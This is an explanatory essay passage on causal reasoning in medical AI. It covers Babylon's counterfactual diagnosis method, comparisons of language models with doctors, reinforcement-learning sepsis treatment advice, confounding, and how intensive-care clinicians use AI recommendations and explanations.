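The corrected versions of SHAP need a causal graph, which researchers often don't have. In *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*, Richens, Lee and Johri (2020) started with a graph that drew on the knowledge of doctors and epidemiologists, and asked how a diagnosis program should use it. All three worked for Babylon Health, a British company that offered an automated symptom checker.

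Most diagnosis programs rank diseases by how likely the patient is to have each one. Richens and colleagues argue that this is the wrong approach, because a doctor wants to find the disease causing the symptoms. A patient can easily have a disease unrelated to those symptoms.

### Three layers and a rule for combining causes

The program's causal graph has three layers, with arrows running from risk factors, such as smoking, to diseases, and from diseases to symptoms. The graph covers hundreds of risk factors, diseases and symptoms, each either present or absent in a patient. Its builders took the frequencies of diseases and risk factors from epidemiological data, and consulted doctors and medical sources to set the strength of each arrow.

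If chest pain had 20 possible causes, the builders would need its probability for every combination of them, which is more than a million numbers. A simplifying rule called noisy-OR cuts this to 21. It gives each disease that the patient has a separate chance to trigger the symptom, and the symptom appears if at least one disease succeeds. The symptom is therefore absent only if every trigger fails:

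P(symptom absent) = λ₀ × λ₁ × λ₂ × …

For each disease the patient has, the formula includes one λ, the probability that the disease fails to trigger the symptom. λ₀ is the probability that nothing outside the network triggers it. Suppose angina fails to trigger chest pain in 40% of the patients who have it, and all other causes fail in 70%. A patient with angina then has a 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% chance of no chest pain and a 72% chance of chest pain.

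### The elderly smoker

In the paper's main example, an elderly smoker reports chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Many elderly smokers have emphysema, a lung disease, but it probably didn't cause these symptoms. Angina, in which the heart muscle gets too little blood, is a better diagnosis.

The two rankings can differ. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of elderly smokers have emphysema, 10% have angina, and emphysema causes none of the three symptoms.

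| Symptom | Chance that angina triggers it | Chance that something else does | Share of angina patients who have it | Share of those who would lose it without angina |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest pain | 60% | 30% | 72% | 58% |
| Nausea | 20% | 30% | 44% | 32% |
| Fatigue | 20% | 40% | 52% | 23% |

The three symptoms together raise the probability of angina from 10% to 34%. The probability of emphysema stays at 40%, because the symptoms are no evidence for or against emphysema once the doctor knows the patient's age and smoking history. A program that ranks diseases by probability therefore puts emphysema first.

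The last column of the table instead shows the effect of removing a disease. Out of 100 patients with angina, 72 have chest pain. Angina alone triggered the pain in 42 of them, both angina and something else did in 18, and only something else did in 12. Removing angina would end the pain in the first 42, or 58% of the 72.

Richens and colleagues use such numbers to define the expected disablement of a disease, which is the number of present symptoms that would be expected to disappear if someone removed the disease:

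Expected disablement of D = Σ |S₊ \ S′₊| × P(S′ | E, do(D = 0))

E is everything the doctor knows about the patient, and S₊ is the set of symptoms the patient has. S′ is one possible set of findings after disease D is removed, and S′₊ is the set of symptoms still present in it. |S₊ \ S′₊| is the number of symptoms that have gone. The sum runs over every possible S′.

For angina this comes to 0.34 × (0.58 + 0.32 + 0.23) = 0.38 symptoms. For emphysema it is zero, so angina now ranks first. Emphysema doesn't explain this patient's chest pain, but the 40% figure for it is still correct, and a doctor might want to test the patient's lungs because of it.

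To calculate this counterfactual, the program uses two linked copies of the network. One represents the patient as they are, and the other represents the same patient without the disease. The copies share chance events, so a trigger that failed in one also fails in the other.

If two diseases each trigger the same symptom, curing only one leaves the symptom in place, so disablement doesn't count the symptom toward either disease. The paper therefore also proposes expected sufficiency, the number of symptoms expected to remain if someone removed every cause except the disease in question. Angina alone would have been enough to cause the chest pain in 60 of the 72 patients, including the 18 with two causes.

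### A test on 1,671 written cases

Hospital records are a poor test of diagnosis because some of the diagnoses in them are wrong. Richens and colleagues instead used vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented patients. A panel of doctors wrote 1,671 of them, each with a known disease, and other doctors checked that they were realistic.

A separate group of 44 doctors each diagnosed at least 50 vignettes. They could list several diseases per vignette and listed 2.58 on average. For each vignette, the program returned a list of the same length as the doctor's. An answer counted as correct if the true disease was on the list.

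| | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Doctors | 71.40% |
| Ranking by probability | 72.52% |
| Ranking by expected disablement | 77.22% |
| Ranking by expected sufficiency | 77.26% |

With expected sufficiency, the program did at least as well as 33 of the 44 doctors. The improvement over ranking by probability was 2.5 percentage points when the program could name one disease, but it was larger for longer lists. With more than five diseases on the list, the program missed about 30% fewer diagnoses. Longer lists matter because a doctor often orders tests to rule out the second or third possibility.

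The counterfactual ranking improved most on the probability ranking when the disease was rare. It placed the true disease higher in 29.2% of vignettes about rare diseases and 32.9% of those about very rare ones, compared with about 15% for very common diseases. It placed the true disease lower in only 1.9% of all vignettes.

Both rankings used the same network, so the difference between them can only come from the change of question. This makes the comparison convincing. But the network was full of causal knowledge, so the test did not compare a program that has such knowledge with one that lacks it, and it doesn't support the paper's claim that causal reasoning is a "vital missing ingredient".

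The comparison with doctors is weaker. The doctors could read extra case notes that the program did not use, but the program chose from a fixed list of diseases that always included the right one. The vignettes also suit the method, because their writers began with a disease and described the symptoms it typically causes. Real patients may have several diseases at once, or none that a doctor can identify. The paper originally declared no competing interests, but in *Author Correction*, Richens, Lee and Johri (2021) disclosed that all three were Babylon employees, and they also made the code and most of the data public.

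### Later causal programs

Babylon collapsed in 2023, but other researchers have kept working on causal diagnosis. *Electronic medical record-based causal network modeling for acute myocardial infarction diagnosis* describes a causal network for diagnosing heart attacks. Its developers built it from hospital records with the help of software that searches data for causal structure. This method requires less work from experts, but an unrecorded cause can lead the software to the wrong structure, as diabetes would in the kidney simulation.

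In *From Signals to Causes*, Das and Tan (2026) apply the same order, from risk factors to disease to signs, to medical scans. They add that the scanner affects the image but not the disease, so a good model should give the same answer when a hospital buys a new scanner. They propose a framework but have not tested a program based on it.

Other projects combine counterfactuals with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *DiagLoop* (2026) starts with established rules about which signs each condition produces and varies the condition or the patient to create new training cases. It then checks the new cases against the same rules, so a mistake in the rules could go unnoticed.

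*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) has a language model propose a diagnosis, rewrite the case with the supporting evidence changed, and reconsider. If angina becomes less likely when chest pain is removed from the notes, the chest pain mattered to the diagnosis. This is almost the reverse of expected disablement, which estimates whether the pain would remain if the angina were removed. Like a counterfactual explanation of a model, the method tests how the model uses evidence, and it cannot show what is causing the symptoms.

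### Language models that beat doctors without a graph

Language models now outperform doctors in many written tests of diagnosis without using an expert-built causal graph. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested a model on 76 real emergency cases, among other tasks. According to epocrates, the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis at the first assessment in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians. Fortune (2026) reports that the two doctors who graded the answers did not know which came from the AI.

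In October 2026, Microsoft published results for its MAI-DxO system. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes it as more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. A Chinese news report, *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (凤凰网, 2026), gives accuracies of about 83% for MAI-DxO and 36% for the physicians on 304 difficult cases from a medical journal. In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors, including one who looks for evidence against the favoured diagnosis.

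One patient had weak legs, frequent falls, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disorders and gave a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to the patient's earlier stomach surgery and lack of fruit, proposed scurvy, and confirmed it with a vitamin C test. Expected disablement also favours a single disease that accounts for many symptoms.

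*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors and AI systems on 150 invented primary-care patients. Doctors ranked the correct disease first in 57.0% of cases, four general-purpose language models in 66.7% to 78.7%, and a system sold by the researchers' own company in 82.0%.

There seems to be no published test of language models on Babylon's vignettes. Scores from different tests are not comparable, since doctors' scores range from 36% to 71% depending on the cases and the rules. But the results count against a prediction by Richens and colleagues, who expected machine learning without causal reasoning to struggle to surpass human experts in certain domains. Either diagnosis from written cases is not one of those domains, or language models have picked up some causal reasoning from the medical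 texts in their training. *Critique of impure reason* calls their ability to reason about causes a matter of debate, and accuracy scores cannot settle that debate.

Language models do less well at other parts of a doctor's work. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models, which averaged 66.6% for the diagnosis but only 43.6% for weighing it against the alternatives. In *KlinikeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models question simulated patients and order tests. Claude Opus 5 named the right disease in 90.7% of cases, but it also asked every essential question and took every required step in only 29.4%. The counterfactual ranking might be a useful addition to a language model, since it helped most with the diseases further down the list, but someone would have to test that.

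### Assumptions that data cannot check

Expected disablement is a counterfactual quantity, so even a perfect experiment may not determine it. Suppose an experiment showed that 72% of people have chest pain with angina and 30% have it without. Under noisy-OR, removing angina would end the pain for 42 of every 72 people with angina and chest pain. But if angina could also suppress pain from other causes, the number could be as high as 70.

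Noisy-OR rules out the higher number because it assumes that a disease never prevents a symptom. This assumption is reasonable for angina and chest pain but false for some other pairs. For example, a disease that weakens the immune system can prevent the fever that an infection would normally cause.

*Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019), an earlier version of the Babylon paper, defends the rule by arguing that a disease can usually produce its symptoms on its own. It accepts that diseases may interact but treats their independence as a good approximation. It also notes that expected sufficiency fails for a symptom that appears only when two diseases are present together. *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations* notes that designers cannot automatically check the expert knowledge behind such assumptions.

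Another assumption is that the graph needs no arrows between diseases, although diabetes, for example, can cause kidney disease. Unless the builders also list diabetes as a risk factor, removing diabetes in the model has no effect on the kidney disease.

Removing a disease from a graph is also different from treating it. Richens and colleagues suggest that expected disablement captures how likely treatment is to relieve the symptoms. But antibiotics can cure an infection that has already scarred a heart valve, and the patient will still be breathless. Drugs can cause new symptoms too.

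A good score on the vignettes doesn't show that the experts were right about causes. In 1980, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, and few suspected bacteria. A network built then would have had the wrong risk factors for ulcers, but it could still have diagnosed them well from their symptoms. Doctors with the same beliefs would have written the test cases, so the mistake might even have raised the network's score.

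### When the disease is a syndrome

A syndrome is a group of symptoms that tend to occur together. Many syndromes, including irritable bowel syndrome (IBS), have no agreed cause. Doctors diagnose IBS, like migraine, from the symptoms patients report. For IBS, these are recurrent abdominal pain and accompanying changes in bowel habits.

The builders of a network could add IBS as a disease, with arrows to pain, bloating and diarrhoea, and the program would calculate a high expected disablement for a typical patient. This number would mean little, because IBS is the name for these symptoms when no other disease explains them, so it is true almost by definition that removing IBS would remove them. The same claim about coeliac disease, in which gluten provokes the immune system to attack the gut, can be tested by having the patient stop eating gluten. If the symptoms persist, the diagnosis may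 be wrong or incomplete.

The intervention itself is also unclear, because a single "remove IBS" switch does not specify what is being corrected. Researchers have linked IBS to oversensitive nerves in the gut, altered gut bacteria, earlier infections and poor absorption of bile acids. Correcting each of these would have different effects, and different patients may have different problems.

Some syndromes may not fit a three-layer graph. The psychologist Denny Borsboom has proposed that the symptoms of depression cause one another. For example, sleeplessness makes a person tired, tiredness makes it hard to concentrate, and the resulting failures at work lower the person's mood. If he is right, there may be no underlying disease to remove, and the graph would need arrows between symptoms, which the Babylon network does not allow.

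A diagnosis of IBS still helps doctors identify which trials apply to the patient and, after suitable tests, decide that they can stop looking for cancer. A program could justify the diagnosis for these purposes by showing that the patient matches the pattern and that other diseases fit less well. Presenting IBS as the cause of the pain would be what Mesinovic and colleagues call "causal-washing", the use of causal language without strong evidence for it.

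### Naming the cause of angina

Richens and colleagues describe their method as a form of causal attribution, but even a correct attribution may explain very little. Strictly speaking, angina is the name of the chest pain itself, so telling the smoker that angina causes the pain is nearly circular. Saying that the pain comes from narrowed coronary arteries, which supply the heart muscle with blood, is more informative. But the patient can still reasonably ask why the pain comes only on the stairs, or why a brother who smokes just as much has none.

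The computer scientist Tim Miller distinguished attribution from explanation in a 2019 review of research from philosophy and the social sciences. Attribution means identifying causes. Explaining also requires selecting the few causes that matter to the listener and communicating them. The full causal history of the smoker's pain includes the first cigarette, decades of damage to the arteries and the nerve signals that morning. A doctor who recited all of it would probably explain the pain poorly, even though the attribution was thorough. Miller found that people mostly want to know why one thing happened instead of another that they expected.

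The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had made such contrasts central to explanation in *The Scientific Image* (1980). On his account, a why-question consists of a fact, a set of alternatives to it, and a standard for what counts as a relevant answer. A question about the same fact needs a different answer when the alternatives change.

| Question about the smoker | Possible answer |
| --- | --- |
| Why chest pain rather than no pain? | Narrowed arteries limit the blood supply to the heart |
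| Why on the stairs rather than in a chair? | Climbing makes the heart need more oxygen |
| Why this patient rather than a neighbour who never smoked? | Smoking damages arteries |
| Why this patient rather than a brother who smokes as much? | Often nobody knows |

The Babylon program could help with the first and third questions. It could also tell a doctor that it ranked angina above emphysema because removing emphysema would leave the symptoms in place. But the network does not represent what the patient was doing when the pain began, or what else protected the brother.

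Different medical tasks also call for different contrasts, even for the same patient, for example a smoker. Mattioli and Pelillo note that emergency doctors look for immediate causes they can change, while doctors in preventive medicine look for more distant ones, such as lifestyle.

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen sets no limits on what counts as relevant, so an astrologer's answer could qualify as an explanation. In medicine, the obvious remedy is to accept only causes supported by good evidence. The listener's question then determines only which of those causes to mention.

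Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl made the listener's knowledge part of a formal definition in 2005. They represent it as the set of situations that the listener considers possible. A fact explains an outcome for that listener if it meets four conditions:

- The listener already accepts that the outcome occurred.
- The fact would be a cause of the outcome in every situation the listener considers possible in which the fact is true.
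- It includes no unnecessary detail.
- The listener did not already know whether it was true.

The fourth condition means that an explanation that helps one person can be useless to another. A cardiologist who has watched the smoker struggle on a treadmill but hasn't seen the scan learns something from "narrowed arteries". A patient who has known about the arteries for years doesn't, but might learn something from hearing that cold air and a heavy meal can bring on the pain. For people who don't know how narrowed arteries could cause pain, Halpern and Pearl allow the explanation to include that causal link.

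An explanation can satisfy all four conditions of the definition and still be false, because the listener may hold mistaken beliefs and may never have considered the real situation. This is a serious limitation if the purpose is warranted trust, so a doctor also needs evidence that the explanation is correct.

The philosopher Paul Thagard's account depends more on what medicine knows about the disease. In *How Scientists Explain Disease* (1999), he argues that doctors explain an illness by fitting a general network of causes to a particular patient. Mattioli and Pelillo describe such a network as a coherent combination of statistical, mechanistic and experiential evidence. They also cite Ren Zong Qiu, who attributes most diseases to a "web of causation", and Staffan Norell, who warns that too much detail can obscure an explanation.

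For angina, the network would connect smoking, high blood pressure, cholesterol and inherited risk to fatty deposits in the coronary arteries. The deposits restrict blood flow, exertion raises the demand for blood, and the shortage causes pain. A doctor would then mark which of these factors the smoker has. The Babylon graph looks similar but leaves out the deposits and the restricted flow. Its arrow from angina to chest pain has a probability but doesn't show how angina causes the pain.

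As with lithium, doctors could use the treatment before they knew the whole network. Nitroglycerin relieved angina for about a century before researchers discovered that it releases nitric oxide, which widens blood vessels. A network for IBS would have far more gaps, but a doctor could still use it to show a patient which treatments have helped in trials and which proposed causes remain guesses.

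## Treatment advice for sepsis, a syndrome without an agreed mechanism

Sepsis is a syndrome, like IBS, but it can kill within hours, so doctors have to treat it before they know exactly what has gone wrong. It begins with an infection, often in the lungs or urinary tract, then damages organs that the infection may never have reached. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, call it the main cause of death in hospitals. Their AI Clinician recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients in intensive care. Each recommendation is a claim about what will help the patient, but doctors have no agreed mechanism of sepsis to check it against.

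### A diagnosis that doctors have redefined

In 1991 a panel of specialists defined sepsis as an infection plus at least two signs of inflammation, such as a fever, a fast pulse or an abnormal number of white blood cells. Many people with flu fit that definition, and it also missed some very sick patients. In a 2015 study of more than 100,000 intensive-care patients with infection and organ failure in Australia and New Zealand, one in eight had fewer than two of the signs.

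A panel redefined sepsis in 2016 as "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection". Doctors measure the organ dysfunction with the SOFA score, which gives points for failure of the lungs, liver, kidneys, brain, circulation and blood clotting. No test measures the dysregulated response, so doctors infer it from the failing organs.

For decades most researchers thought sepsis was an excessive inflammatory response to infection, but drugs that block inflammatory signals failed in one trial after another. Many patients have suppressed immune defences, sometimes at the same time as the inflammation. Activated protein C, which reduces both clotting and inflammation, lowered the death rate from 31% to 25% in one large trial, and US regulators approved it in 2001. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2011 after a second trial found no benefit. Some researchers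 suspect that "sepsis" covers several conditions that need different treatments.

In septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, blood vessels widen and leak until blood pressure is too low to supply the organs. Intravenous fluid refills the vessels, and drugs called vasopressors, such as norepinephrine, narrow them. Doctors understand these immediate effects well, but not how to balance the two treatments. Excess fluid can leak into the lungs, and too much vasopressor can deprive tissues of blood. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) note that the main international guidelines give only a weak recommendation on the initial amount of fluid and none on when to start vasopressors.

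### From hospital records to a recommended dose

The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which sequence of actions earns the highest reward. A chess program can learn by losing millions of games, but no program could be allowed to experiment on patients that way, so Komorowski and colleagues trained the AI Clinician on doses that doctors had already given.

1. They took the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a teaching hospital in Boston. For each patient they extracted 48 variables, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, in four-hour blocks covering up to three days.
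2. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 "states" with similar readings. The program treats all patients in a state alike, however they got there.
3. The researchers divided fluids and vasopressors into five dose levels each, which gives 25 possible combinations.
4. They set a reward of +100 for a patient who was alive after 90 days and −100 for one who died.
5. They counted how often each dose in each state led to each other state, and left out any transition that occurred fewer than five times.
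6. The program used these counts to calculate the value of every dose in every state, and recommends the dose with the highest value.

The formula for the value of dose a in state s is:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γ × V(s′)]

T is the share of patients who moved to state s′ after receiving the dose, and R is the reward for reaching that state. V is the value of continuing from there with the best available doses, and γ, set at 0.99, slightly reduces the value of later rewards. If a dose led straight to survival for 80% of patients and to death for 20%, its value would be 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60.

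The researchers built 500 versions and selected the one that most reliably appeared to outperform doctors on held-back Boston records. They then evaluated it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other US intensive-care units. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Doctors had given vasopressors 17% of the time, while the AI Clinician recommended them 30% of the time.

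No patient received a dose because the AI Clinician recommended it. To estimate how patients would have fared, the researchers gave more weight to those whose doctors happened to have chosen the recommended doses. A patient's weight is the product of one fraction per decision:

w = Π [π_AI(a | s) / π_doctors(a | s)]

Each fraction is the probability that the AI would choose the dose the patient received, divided by the probability that doctors would choose it. For this calculation, the researchers gave the AI's recommended dose a probability of 99% and split the remaining 1% among the other doses. A single dose that differed from the recommendation could therefore cut a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400.

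The estimated value of the AI's treatment was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors'. Patients who received doses close to the AI's recommendations died least often, and mortality rose as doses got further above or below the recommended amount.

### The reasons that nobody recorded

In the notation of the earlier sections, "give more vasopressor" is a claim about P(Y|do(a), s), but the records show only P(Y|a, s). The two can differ if the state s leaves out a confounder. A doctor may raise the dose because the patient's skin has turned blotchy or because a nurse is worried, and the 48 variables include neither.

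Suppose 1,000 patients have the same recorded state, but half look worse at the bedside. Suppose also that a higher dose cuts everyone's risk of death by a fifth, and doctors mostly give it to those who look worse.

| | Patients who look worse | Patients who look better | Deaths in the records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher dose | 400 patients, 32% die | 100 patients, 8% die | 27.2% |
| Lower dose | 100 patients, 40% die | 400 patients, 10% die | 16% |

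A program trained on these records would recommend the lower dose. If doctors followed it for all 1,000 patients, 250 would die, compared with 200 if everyone got the higher dose.

The bias can also run in the other direction. Doctors sometimes stop vasopressors because a patient is dying and further treatment seems futile, which makes stopping look deadly. Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients who fitted this pattern, but they could not exclude patients whose doctors acted for reasons that were not recorded.

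Testing the system on a second database does not solve the problem, because doctors in other hospitals respond to the same unrecorded signs. Accurate forecasting does not solve it either. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics, reports a simulation in which the model predicted a mortality of 22.47%, when the actual figure was 22.5%. But the simulation used the doctors' own doses, so it shows only that the model can forecast deaths under usual care.

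### What the critics showed

Three of the AI Clinician's developers also helped write a useful critique of the method, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018). The team trained similar programs on records from the same Boston hospital and found that they tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the programs gave a higher value to options that doctors had rarely or never tried.

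Small numbers make this worse. Suppose 60% of patients in some state survive whatever dose they get. If only five of them received a rare dose, there is a one-in-three chance that at least four survived, which would make the rare dose look much better than the usual one. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises earlier criticism that such noisy values can lead to dangerous advice for severely ill patients. Komorowski and colleagues had tried to prevent this by excluding very rare transitions, but by their own count, at most 5% of patients had received the recommended dose in 237 of the 750 states.

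The advice can also depend on arbitrary choices. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states, then repeated the process with different random starting points. The new programs matched the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, the figure fell to 14%. A doctor given one of these recommendations could not know that a rerun on the same data would probably have produced a different one.

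Another problem is that few patients' treatment matches the program's advice from beginning to end. Gottesman and colleagues estimated their program's performance in several ways, and the results varied too much for a firm conclusion about whether it was better than the doctors.

In 2019 Russell Jeter and colleagues reported that in most of their runs, a policy of never giving drugs scored higher than the doctors' actual treatment. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this comparison keeps only the healthiest patients, those who needed no drugs, and that the AI Clinician recommends plenty of vasopressor. They are right that the AI Clinician is not a no-drug policy, but they also concede in their reply that the scoring method can make a terrible policy look good.

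Patients died least often when their doses matched the recommended ones, but this does not show that the recommendations were good. A program that always recommended no vasopressor would match the doses of the healthiest patients and differ most from those of the sickest, who get the most. Mortality would rise with the difference between the recommended and actual doses, even though the advice was useless.

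Later research has found similar problems outside sepsis. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), which applied reinforcement learning to a registry of 129,000 stroke patients, reports that the programs' estimates of the value of their advice were 5 to 131 times too high.

Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and called for prospective tests. They had good reason to try the method, since decades of research had not established how much fluid an individual patient needs or when to start vasopressors.

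Two large trials have since tested the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice, though not the system itself. *Restrictive vs Liberal Fluid Strategies Similar for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension*, in Physician's Weekly, describes a trial in which 1,563 patients received either less fluid with earlier vasopressors or more fluid first. The first strategy did not significantly reduce deaths. Peake and colleagues ran a similar trial with 1,000 patients at 51 hospitals. Patients in both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. Fluid on the lungs was less common in the group that got less fluid (0.6% against 5.0%).

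These results undermine the idea that doctors could save many lives simply by shifting from fluids to vasopressors. They do not refute the AI Clinician, which varies its advice from patient to patient.

### When to start vasopressin

More recent research addresses a narrower decision, when to start vasopressin, a hormone that doctors add when norepinephrine alone does not raise blood pressure enough. Guidelines suggest adding it once the norepinephrine dose reaches about 0.25 to 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute, but the 2026 review *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* describes the best time as still uncertain.

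Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained a reinforcement-learning model on 3,608 patients in California to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. They applied it to the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals. The model would have started vasopressin in 87% of these patients, while doctors started it in 31%. It would also have started vasopressin when patients were receiving a lower median dose of norepinephrine (0.20 instead of 0.37). After statistical adjustment, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when the doctors' decisions agreed with the model's.

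The researchers calculated how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to produce this result by itself. The formula for this "E-value" is:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

RR is the risk ratio, inverted if it is below 1. An odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of roughly √0.81 = 0.9, which inverts to 1.11 and gives an E-value of 1.46. A hidden factor could therefore explain the whole result if it made agreement with the model 1.46 times as likely and divided the risk of death by 1.46. By the same formula, ratios of about 1.27 would be enough to make the result statistically non-significant.

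Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) point out in *ABC'S of AI* that the model did not account for which antibiotics patients received or whether surgeons had removed the source of the infection. A team that quickly gives antibiotics and removes the source may also be quick to start vasopressin.

Murray and colleagues also question the model's rewards. The model lost 20 points for a death but gained a point when the norepinephrine dose fell, so many small gains could outweigh a death. Vasopressin raises blood pressure, which lets doctors reduce norepinephrine, so the model could gain those points whether or not the patient benefited. The CAST trial showed the danger of judging a treatment by an intermediate measure. Kalimouttou and colleagues found an advantage for the model on deaths alone. But the link between following the model and lower mortality was no longer statistically significant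 when they weighted the rewards equally or used two-hour blocks.

SHAP values showed that the model relied most on the time since shock began, the SOFA score, the norepinephrine dose and lactate, a sign of poor blood supply. These values describe when the model starts vasopressin, but give no reason to expect the drug to help. Kalimouttou and colleagues base that expectation on biology, since patients in septic shock often have too little natural vasopressin and the drug may raise the filtering pressure in the kidneys. They also suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer monitoring, which would then be a confounder.

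Randomised trials are less encouraging. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*, another review, reports that two large trials of vasopressin found no overall reduction in deaths. In one of them, 26.5% of the less severely ill patients died within 28 days with vasopressin and 35.7% without it. This is consistent with starting vasopressin early, but it comes from a subgroup. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled estimate of 5% fewer deaths across trials, with a margin of error that includes no effect. They consider the 2025 result better than expected.

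A trial at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho is testing the timing directly. According to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, each hospital alternates between periods of starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors is low and periods of starting it when that dose is four times as high. The primary outcome is death within 28 days. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists 2,050 participants and a primary completion date of July 2026, but the investigators do not seem to have published results yet. A clear result in favour of starting early would support a simple threshold that any doctor could apply, but the model would still need its own trial.

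### How intensive-care doctors used the advice

Doctors who receive such advice cannot easily tell whether it is right. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes the effect of a treatment on an individual sepsis patient as "largely unknowable". In that study, Venkatesh Sivaraman and colleagues gave 24 intensive-care clinicians real cases and recommendations from a system based on the AI Clinician. Some ignored the advice and others trusted it, but many negotiated, the researchers' term for following one part of a recommendation while rejecting or delaying another. Explanations generally made the clinicians more confident in the AI.

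Doctors can become more confident without changing their decisions. In another 2023 experiment, Myura Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and vasopressor doses for patients shown on a screen. Depending on the case, the doctors saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with a list of the features that most influenced it. The AI's suggestions significantly changed the prescriptions, but adding the explanation did not increase this effect. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful were no more likely to be influenced by them.

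In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tracked the eye movements of 19 intensive-care doctors as they treated a mannequin in a simulated hospital room. Each doctor saw six cases, four with safe advice and two with advice to give a dangerously high or low dose. The researchers invented the advice and showed four kinds of explanation beside it.

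Doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe (962 fixations on average, against 704). Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference too small for a study of this size to confirm. On average, the doctors' final vasopressor doses were much further from the unsafe advice than from the safe advice, so they seem to have recognised many bad doses without help from the explanations.

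The experiment could not show whether a better explanation would have helped. The researchers used the same explanations for a patient whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so the explanations contained no clue that the advice was unsafe.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested a real model's advice, which was often poor. On past records, the model's recommendations scored better than doctors' decisions overall, but this advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case. A panel of five sepsis experts rated every possible treatment for six complex cases, which the researchers then gave to 228 US critical-care physicians.

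| | Share of choices the experts rated optimal |
| --- | --- |
| Always following the model's single recommendation | 31.8% |
| Physicians without AI | 47.1% |
| Physicians shown a single recommendation | 56.3% |
| Physicians shown several options to consider | 47.9% |
| Physicians shown options to avoid | 42.9% |

Physicians shown a single recommendation chose treatments that experts rated far higher than the recommended one. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a treatment one step away from it, and these choices were usually better than more distant ones. Sivaraman and colleagues think a specific proposal prompted physicians to reassess the patient. But the improvement over unaided physicians was not statistically significant, and physicians moved towards the exact recommendation about as much when it was poor as when it was good. The ratings are also opinions about a disease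 on which experts disagree, and they are not evidence of which patients would have lived.

### Grounds for trust at the bedside

Explanations get much more favourable results when clinicians are asked whether they like them. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) showed 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians the tool's results with and without SHAP values. The participants interpreted the values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments. All 30 preferred the version with SHAP values and said every time that it helped them understand how the algorithm had reached its result. This is good evidence that clinicians can read a SHAP chart, but the main outcomes did not include whether the chart helped anyone spot a wrong result. Nagendran's experiments also give reason to doubt that doctors' ratings of an explanation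 predict what they do.

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care what would make them trust an AI system. The researchers showed them alerts that correctly predicted a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same alert, or ranked the reasons differently. Most participants did not mind as long as the alert was right, because they would examine the patient anyway.

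The interviewees wanted evidence that the system worked, preferably from a hospital like their own. They also wanted its output to fit their understanding of the patient, and they expected their trust to grow or shrink as they saw how often the system was right. They valued explanations most when a tool was new, a case was complex or a clinician was inexperienced.

These are sensible grounds for trusting an alert. Staff can see within hours whether the patient got worse, so they can learn over a few months how often the system is right. Treatment may prevent some of the predicted deterioration, but the feedback is still useful.

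Advice on treatment provides no such feedback. If a doctor follows the AI Clinician and the patient survives, the doctor doesn't learn what another dose would have done. Many sepsis patients survive with any reasonable treatment, and some die even with the best care. A doctor could therefore become more confident in the system over years of use without learning whether it helps. One senior doctor in the Australian study would trust an AI to list the patients to see first, but said, "I do not trust it to tell me what dose of drug to use".

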